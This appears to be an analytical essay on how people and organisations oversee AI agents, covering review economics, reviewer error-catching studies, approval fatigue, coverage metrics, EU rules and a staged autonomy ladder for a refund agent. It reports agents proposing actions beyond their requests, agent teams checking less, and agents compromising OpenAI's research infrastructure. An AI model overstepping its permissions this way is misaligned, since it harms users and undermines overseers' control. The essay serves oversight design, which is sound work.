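An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the review formula, p × d × L > c, an undo button lowers L, the loss if a failure gets through. In the shop's established high-stakes task, a failure costs $50,000, and a review costs $10 and is worth $300. Suppose a 48-hour delay cuts the loss to $500 whenever someone notices the failure within that time. If they notice 95% of the time, the average loss is 0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,975, and the review is worth about $18. If they notice 99% of the time, the review is worth about $6, which is less than it costs.

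Familiarity still matters in this calculation because it affects p, the chance of failure. With the 48-hour delay and a 99% chance of noticing, reviewing the same action on a task new to the agent, where p is 20%, would be worth about $119. A rule based only on reversibility would treat the two tasks alike, so it would either review the established one unnecessarily or leave the new one unchecked. Auto mode treats the current project as trusted and any system the user has not listed as external, but it does not account for whether the agent is doing a familiar kind of work.

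The main gap in approval systems is mistakes that people could undo but don't notice. When a developer accepts code in a language they can't read, every line is reversible, but that doesn't help if nobody finds the bug. An approval system that checks one action at a time is also poorly suited to finding it, because each edit may be harmless and the finished program still wrong. In these cases, reviewing the finished work is a better use of a person's time, but it depends on finding a reviewer who knows the subject.

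In the shop's refund job, a rule about irreversible actions should stop the agent from running its code against the live payment service, however people had described the job beforehand. The same rule would let the agent write the wrong policy for partial refunds into the code, because an edit to a project file is easy to undo. Once the shop puts that code into use, however, every wrong refund moves real money. Someone who knows the refund policy should therefore read the change before it goes live, even if the approval system allowed every step.

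## Experiments on people who supervise agents

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies this argument to AI agents. Recent experiments support part of it. People who supervised agents missed many errors while feeling confident, and they understood the work less well than people who did it themselves. The experiments don't yet show that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time.

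By planting errors, researchers can also estimate d, the chance that a review catches a failure.

### What carries over from older automation

Research on earlier systems describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a loss of attention through repetition. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing the same kind many times. Repeated approval prompts cause the same loss of attention, known as approval fatigue, which developers also describe in interviews.

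The findings on warnings probably apply well to approval prompts. Like browser warnings, these prompts interrupt other work, are easy to dismiss and nearly always flag something harmless. Claude Code users accepted 93% of their prompts. The loss of practice that Bainbridge described is also plausible, but it would take months to develop, so an hour-long experiment can't detect it.

Findings about how quickly control-room operators notice a fault are harder to apply to people who supervise agents. An operator can watch for a reading outside its normal range, but when an agent applies the wrong refund rule, no alarm goes off and the work can look finished.

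### How many planted errors people catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent and six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, an error that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

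Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so d depends heavily on the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is right.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

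Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates the benefit of checking for longer. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with careful reading.

Skill in Python mattered, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. The last column of the table applies the earlier review formula to a task that is new to the agent, with a 20% chance of failure and a $500 loss.

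| Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% | $17 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% | $39 |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% | $57 |

So the invented values of d in the earlier calculation (60% for a supervisor who knows the work and 10% for one who doesn't) were reasonable for errors of this kind. But the groups are small, and the beginners' 17% comes from about a dozen tasks.

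Attention may also fade quickly after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and a visible failure made no difference to the overall catch rate.

### When the work is new to the supervisor

None of these experiments randomly varied how familiar supervisors were with the task, and no other published experiment on agents appears to have done so. The comparison by Python skill is between different people, who may also differ in patience or general ability.

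The closest evidence comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals the same data-science task, the same agent and 30 minutes. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left. The task description stated that this information was missing.

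Without intervention, the agent made up a rule for who counted as a leaver, then predicted leavers from the same data. For example, it might label everyone who sends few emails as a leaver and then find that sending few emails predicts leaving. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate and still be useless for predicting who will leave. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

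Two of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise noticed the circular reasoning in their models, and none of the other twelve did. On questions about their own work, the experts scored 51% on average and the novices 22%. But three experts scored zero, including one who had handed the job to three subagents (helper agents), ignored their intermediate reasoning and run out of time to review the result.

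Looking took time, and the seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of what the task required, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. The experts' work was only slightly more valid than the novices', at 59% compared with 50%, and that difference is too small to mean much in a sample this size.

Participants who were more comfortable delegating before the session were more confident in the result afterwards, but their work was no better. A firm that lets its most confident staff supervise unfamiliar work may therefore not get its best reviewers.

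A cleaner test would use two codebases and two groups of engineers, with each group knowing only one codebase. Every engineer would supervise the agent on both, with errors planted in each. Comparing each engineer's results on the two codebases would separate the effect of knowing the code from that of being a good engineer. It would also show whether people check unfamiliar code more carefully and whether they catch more errors when they do.

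### Finished code that people don't understand

The operators Bainbridge describes lose their skills because the machine does the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect over a single session. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game like tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their code. The others got a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

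The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot's users. Afterwards, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about what was in their code and how it worked. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 puts the average agent user below about 79% of chatbot users.

In a second task, all the students had to extend their websites with only the chatbot's help, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the agent's users starting with better code but understanding it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse, but this comparison needs some caution because the tool also affected how good the first version was.

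The students' background knowledge is more relevant to unfamiliar work. Students who knew more about web programming built better first versions with the chatbot. Nearly everyone did well with the agent, but those who knew less still understood less. So a manager couldn't tell from the finished website whether its author would recognise a mistake in it.

Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. The groups had only seven and six students respectively, and the first group knew more at the start. The experiment measured whether students understood the code, not whether they could find errors in it, and it used GPT-4.1, an old model. A newer model would probably write better code, but that would not in itself help students understand it.

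### Longer looks and better displays

People miss errors in code written by other people, so missing an agent's error isn't necessarily automation bias. To isolate the effect of believing that a machine wrote the code, researchers have to keep the code the same and change only who reviewers are told wrote it.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners during code review. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

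Labeling code as AI-written made people look at it longer. On one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 more seconds, an increase of 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read equally thoroughly with or without the label. Many participants had said that they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly.

This is evidence against the simplest form of automation bias, in which people relax because a machine did the work. It doesn't show that the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not measure how many of them participants found. Marking a task as unfamiliar might similarly lead supervisors to spend longer on it without noticing more problems.

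A better display of the agent's work may not improve reviewers' accuracy either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster review is still useful because it lowers c, the time and effort each check takes. The added confidence could be harmful if it leads people to check less.

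### Approving actions nobody requested

Reviewing code requires technical knowledge, but many approval prompts are about everyday matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, appointments and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had requested and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

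One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Person approves everything | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
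| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then mostly said yes. People in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. After adjustment, the group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between this group and the group with the model was smaller and was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

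Some of these approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, which many travellers would want. Participants were also not spending their own money or exposing their own messages. The results therefore show how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, but not how often they let it do harm.

Yan's experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more, but perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. For private data, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions and nothing they needed that day, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. Participants did not know what requests would come, so keeping the choice open was understandable, but it meant deciding when a request arrived, and most people then said yes.

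### Where to put the checkpoints

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined tasks in which one early mistake spoils everything after it. The simulated agents filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The shopping task had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance that all eight were right was 0.875^8, or about 34%.

If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds at 20 seconds each. A check after the fourth step would catch the mistake with only four steps to redo, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake is in the last step, the earlier check only adds time. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this tradeoff that finds the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

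Forty-eight people tried both checking at intermediate points and checking only at the end. They took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 without, or 13.5% less time. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to look over, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

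Participants expected fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as shopping, even though the agent often failed at them. They judged the tasks by how easy they would be for a person. Scheduling checks by the agent's error rate would avoid that mistake, but that rate is available only for tasks where the agent has a track record.

The experiment compared a few checks with a single check at the end, not with approving every action. Its main results concerned time and preference rather than missed errors. It therefore shows that well-placed checks can reduce rework, but not that people can safely answer fewer prompts.

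### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents make good oversight steadily less likely. Agents produce more than anyone can read and keep asking for approval, so people take shortcuts. People also lose the skills needed to judge the work because the agent does it for them. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as fluent summaries that are easy to skim.

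The evidence is better for the first steps than for the later ones. The students who used an agent understood less, and the Python programmers were confident in code with defects they had missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* supports the claim of long-term decline mainly with research on other uses of AI and automation and with users' own accounts. None of the experiments followed supervisors for weeks. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved within a single session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw their first-round results between rounds, but the study had no group without feedback, so the improvement may have come from feedback, practice or both.

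Accident reports suggest that fatigue matters but can't prove it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Some of the users who let actions through may have grown tired after hundreds of prompts, but others may have turned the prompts off on the first day.

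Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose several aids to judgement:

- Before seeing the agent's recommendation, people record their own.
- At high-stakes moments, the software asks what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent groups related actions so that a person can review them together.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Employers plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them.

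Canaries are especially useful because they measure d in a firm's own work. If the online shop planted 30 errors and a reviewer caught 12, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 25% to 58%. Someone would have to remove the missed errors before the code went live. According to the paper, monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, staff may start working to the measure, and users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

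One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The Python experiment gives this some support, since people who had used agents more were no better at catching defects. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that these would help but argues that they aren't enough. This fits Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that a better display did not make people more accurate.

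A stronger reply is that people could oversee agents well if they had fewer decisions to make and each one mattered. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, but they disagree about how much this would achieve.

We can write d = s × r, where s is the chance that a person sees the failure and r is the chance that they recognise it and act. Suppose someone who sees every action has an r of 40%. If a filter reduces the number of prompts but hides a fifth of the failures, s falls to 80%, and r has to rise above 50% for the filter to improve d. Fewer prompts might raise r that much by reducing fatigue.

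In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer prompts didn't help them block more overreaching actions. A model removed eight of the eleven harmless prompts and passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, but people still blocked slightly fewer of those actions than people who saw every prompt. The session took about 11 minutes, probably too little time for fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts might still help someone at the end of a working day. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar finding from a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. The strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

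Better placement therefore seems to work mainly by changing s. When a task is new to the supervisor, the main problem is likely to be r. The Python beginners could read every line of the agent's code but still missed about five in six silent defects.

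## How organisations divide the work of oversight

Unlike a single supervisor, an organisation can give each check to someone who knows the subject. It also has to decide what to leave unchecked, because companies that use agents heavily produce far more than their staff can read. Some companies now have agents review other agents' work, and some publish figures on how much people are still involved. Those figures are weak evidence of how many failures anyone catches.

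### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study's data include personnel records, usage logs, calendars, internal messages, hiring managers' notes on candidates and interviews with 17 employees.

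The ratio depends on what counts as an hour. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers counted only sessions that an employee directed, left out waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week. Shorter waits apparently counted as agent hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.1 to 1 for its research organisation in mid-August, while Dominguez gives 19 to 1 for Anthropic's. The companies may count hours differently, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much.

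Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for several departments, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one person's agent output for a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
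| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since some is probably code that tests can check. But checking can take much longer than reading. An accountant might read a page of ledger entries in two minutes but need an hour to compare them with the invoices.

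Employees have responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, such as writing specifications for groups of agents, building monitors and having one agent review another. Dominguez reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are shares of sessions and don't measure how much working time people spent managing agents.

The number of written standing instructions for agents also grew in a year from a few hundred to 8,500, more than two per employee. Somebody therefore has to find the ones that are out of date or contradict each other.

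### Whether waiting agents are a problem

The study's most quoted figure is that agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, and Dominguez describes it similarly. The article's summary line instead refers to 80% of session delays, a different quantity. If delays took up half of a session, 80% of them would be only 40% of the elapsed time. The elapsed-time version is probably right, since two accounts agree on it.

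The share of time spent waiting for people depends heavily on how long gaps are counted. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that measuring by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. In coding sessions analysed by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, waiting for people took up 91.6% of the elapsed time. When the researchers counted no more than an hour of each gap, the share fell to 64.3%. About 90% of the waiting time came from waits longer than an hour.

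The average wait was 39.5 minutes, but half lasted less than 1.4 minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute could read 350 words in 1.4 minutes, with no time left to type the next request. For oversight, the short waits therefore look more worrying than the long ones, although some people may have been reading while the agent worked.

If agents spent 80% of the hours in the six-to-one ratio waiting, they were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures may be based on different ways of counting long waits.

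Hochstein reasonably objects that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent draws no salary and uses little computing power, so the main drawback of waiting is delay. If a developer at the online shop takes an afternoon to read the refund code properly, that is worth four idle agent hours.

Delay becomes more serious when requests pile up. Suppose agents send requests to one reviewer at random times, and each takes ten minutes on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the reviewer starts is

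ρ/(1 − ρ) × 10 minutes,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. At 50%, the wait is ten minutes, and at 90% it is 90 minutes. Real queues would be shorter, because a waiting agent usually sends no further requests.

If the busy reviewer spends five minutes on each request instead of ten, ρ falls from 90% to 45% and the average wait drops from 90 minutes to about four. A manager who tracks only waiting time will therefore see a large improvement when reviewers stop reading carefully.

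Sorting requests by urgency is a better way to shorten the wait for urgent decisions. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened can sound as alarmed as one with a bleeding finger. Some employees have built an agent to sort other agents' requests. Reviewers still have as much time for each decision, but the approach works only if the sorting agent recognises the urgent requests.

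### What coverage figures leave out

Companies have started to publish figures about oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

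Coverage, the share of agents' actions that a person or program checks, is the simplest figure to report. In the formula d = s × r, coverage is close to s, the chance of seeing a failure, but it doesn't measure r, the chance of recognising it. If one company checks 95% of actions and recognises 20% of the failures it sees, it catches 19% of all failures. Another company that checks 50% and recognises 60% catches 30%, with little more than half the coverage.

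The timing of a check also matters. A company that reviews every agent action the next morning could report full coverage but would be too late to stop an irreversible payment. Outside evaluators could help most by testing the checks, for instance by planting errors and recording how many the company catches in time.

An automated reviewer can check every code change and still miss most of the bugs that cause incidents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. When Anthropic tried the reviewer on old changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

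All of those bugs had got past Anthropic's earlier checks, so they were probably harder than average to find. The result is therefore a useful estimate of what the reviewer adds to existing checks. If the earlier checks catch 60 of every 100 bugs, the reviewer would catch about 13 of the remaining 40, for a total of 73. The result is much less useful for deciding whether the reviewer can replace people, because it doesn't show how many of the other 60 the reviewer would find.

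Other companies report how often humans are involved, but not how often they check the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. That figure would include a developer who directs an agent and merges the result unread, but arguably not one who only reads a finished change carefully and approves it. It is therefore good evidence that agents still depend on people, but weak evidence that people catch the agents' mistakes.

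OpenAI's figures are similar. In September 2026, the company reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI could classify only tasks with a clear outcome. Interventions may have helped the agents succeed, so the figure doesn't show how agents perform without intervention.

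A fall in interventions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Engineers who stop checking the work also stop correcting it, so less careful supervision could raise the success rate. The increase is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but having someone else check a sample of the finished work would show how much of the improvement is real.

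### Making someone responsible

Adding more checkers can make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them along. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

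Adding checkers can let more failures through if each one relaxes because of the others. If one checker catches 60% of failures, 40% get through. With three independent checkers who each catch 60%, only about 6% would get through (0.4³). But if each relaxes and catches only 25%, about 42% get through (0.75³), slightly more than with one careful checker.

The study tested agents, so it can't show that a safety lead would have the same effect among people. But the risk could arise at the online shop if the developer assumes that the automatic reviewer has read the refund code, the reviewer was set up to look for security flaws instead, and the customer-service manager assumes that developers have checked the refund rules. The shop could avoid this by naming one person who must confirm that the code follows the refund policy.

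That person has to know the policy. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular field. This makes sense for someone who directs agents across several fields, but it is a riskier way to choose reviewers, who may not notice a wrong line of code through good general judgement alone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with weaker Python skills missed more silent defects.

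Future reviewers also need somewhere to learn. Token Runner reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic could hire senior engineers from other companies for years, but this would not work if the whole industry relied on it.

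A company's existing specialists may also get fewer requests for help. OpenAI's researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to office hours run by other teams. Several of those teams saw attendance fall in 2026 as agents took on more of the troubleshooting, and one stopped holding sessions and worked on other improvements instead. This saves the specialists time, but if an agent gives three teams the same bad workaround, there may be no specialist who sees all three cases and recognises the pattern.

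The changes extend beyond AI companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. As Anthropic's customers, these companies may have been more enthusiastic than others.

The study distinguishes automation that managers introduce from experiments that employees start. The difference probably affects who can oversee the work. When managers automate invoice processing, they can appoint a reviewer and keep one record of the agent's mistakes. If twenty employees each set up their own agent instead, a colleague may have to ask all twenty whether such an agent can be trusted with invoices. The employee who built an agent may also be the only person who knows what it does. If that employee leaves, whoever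 supervises the agent may find the task unfamiliar.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
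- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

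The online shop's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. If the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, both articles would apply, and it would be hard to describe a manager's approval of the rankings without checking them as effective oversight. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company could give its reviewer training, a clear display and a stop button, and still not know whether the reviewer catches 10% of bad rankings or 60%.

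The Act puts part of the burden of oversight on the builder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that, in practice, almost all of it falls on users, who are told to review an agent's work but mostly lack the means to do so. At Anthropic's volumes, nobody could follow an instruction to review everything. A builder could do more by logging what the agent changed, holding back irreversible actions and making it easy to draw a random sample for review.

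Article 14 also does not specify how oversight should change as an agent gains experience. The 2026 Singapore Consensus addresses this with the principle that people can relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. An organisation applying this principle has to decide how much evidence is enough to relax the requirements and what would make it tighten them again.

### A ladder of earned autonomy

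Suppose the online shop wants an agent to handle its standard refunds, in which a customer returns a single item on time. The shop handles 900 of these a month. It could move the agent through three stages.

| Stage | Human checking | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who knows the policy approves every refund before payment | 99 refunds in a row with no error found |
| 2 | Payments wait 48 hours, and the reviewer checks a random half of them in that time | 498 checked refunds in a row with no error found |
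| 3 | Payments still wait 48 hours, and the reviewer audits 99 random refunds a month | None, as this is the last stage |

The numbers use the same arithmetic as the earlier audits and assume a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. The first target rules out a failure rate above 5%, and the second rules out one above 1%. The shop would have to plant some errors to check the 60% figure. It should also count the agent's proposals before anyone corrects them.

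The second target is hard to meet. An agent that fails on 1% of refunds has a 5% chance of meeting it on a first attempt, and one that fails on 0.1% has a 74% chance. A shop that could tolerate more small errors might reasonably set a lower target.

At the third stage, the shop needs a rule for when to move the agent back to the second. Moving it back after a single error would often send back an agent that is still within the limit. The table shows the chance of a return in any one month under three possible rules.

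| Errors found in 99 audits that send the agent back | If the failure rate is 1% | If it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 45% | 95% |
| Two or more | 12% | 80% |
| Three or more | 2% | 57% |

Two errors seems a sensible trigger for sending the agent back. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the shop would have a 96% chance of sending it back within two months. If the rate stayed at 1%, the shop would send it back needlessly about once every eight months, but an agent that reached the third stage will often have a lower failure rate than that. Someone should still find the cause of a single error, and one very costly error should be enough to send the agent back.

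Some events should send the agent back to an earlier stage even before any error appears, because they make its record less relevant. After a new model, a new tool or a change in the refund policy, the agent should return to the second stage. If the reviewer leaves, it should return to the first stage until the shop has measured how many errors the new reviewer catches. Missed audits should also send the agent back, since a month without audits provides no evidence that the failure rate has stayed low. At any stage, a refund that leads the agent to use an unfamiliar system or login should go to a person.

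OpenAI took a similar step on a much larger scale. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used to train them. It later restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it restricted its Astra models further in August, the computing power used for them in that kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline.

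That may have been a harmless way to use spare computers, since the August restrictions concerned Astra's own capabilities. At the shop, a similar substitution could bypass the ladder. If the refund agent goes back to the first stage and approvals become slow, staff may start sending refund requests to the email agent instead. The shop should therefore assign a stage to each combination of agent and task, so that any other agent taking over refunds starts at the first stage.

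One named person, preferably not the manager whose targets depend on fast refunds, should decide when to promote or demote an agent. That manager could explain away the second error, or promote the agent after 450 clean refunds because the sale season is about to start.

The ladder would require more checking if the shop changed models often. The second stage takes at least 33 days at 450 checks a month, so if the shop switched models every two months, the agent would spend more than half its time there. The shop could avoid some of this checking by keeping an older model for refunds while it tests the new one on copies of real requests.

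Rare work may never leave the first stage. If the shop handles ten partial refunds a month on orders that had qualified for free delivery, the agent would need ten months to complete 99 of them, and the policy might change before then. Counting them with the standard refunds would speed this up, but it would hide failures on the rare kind. The change to the payment code is a single job, so there are no similar jobs from which to build a record. Someone who knows the refund policy would have to review it, even if the agent had reached the third stage on everything else.
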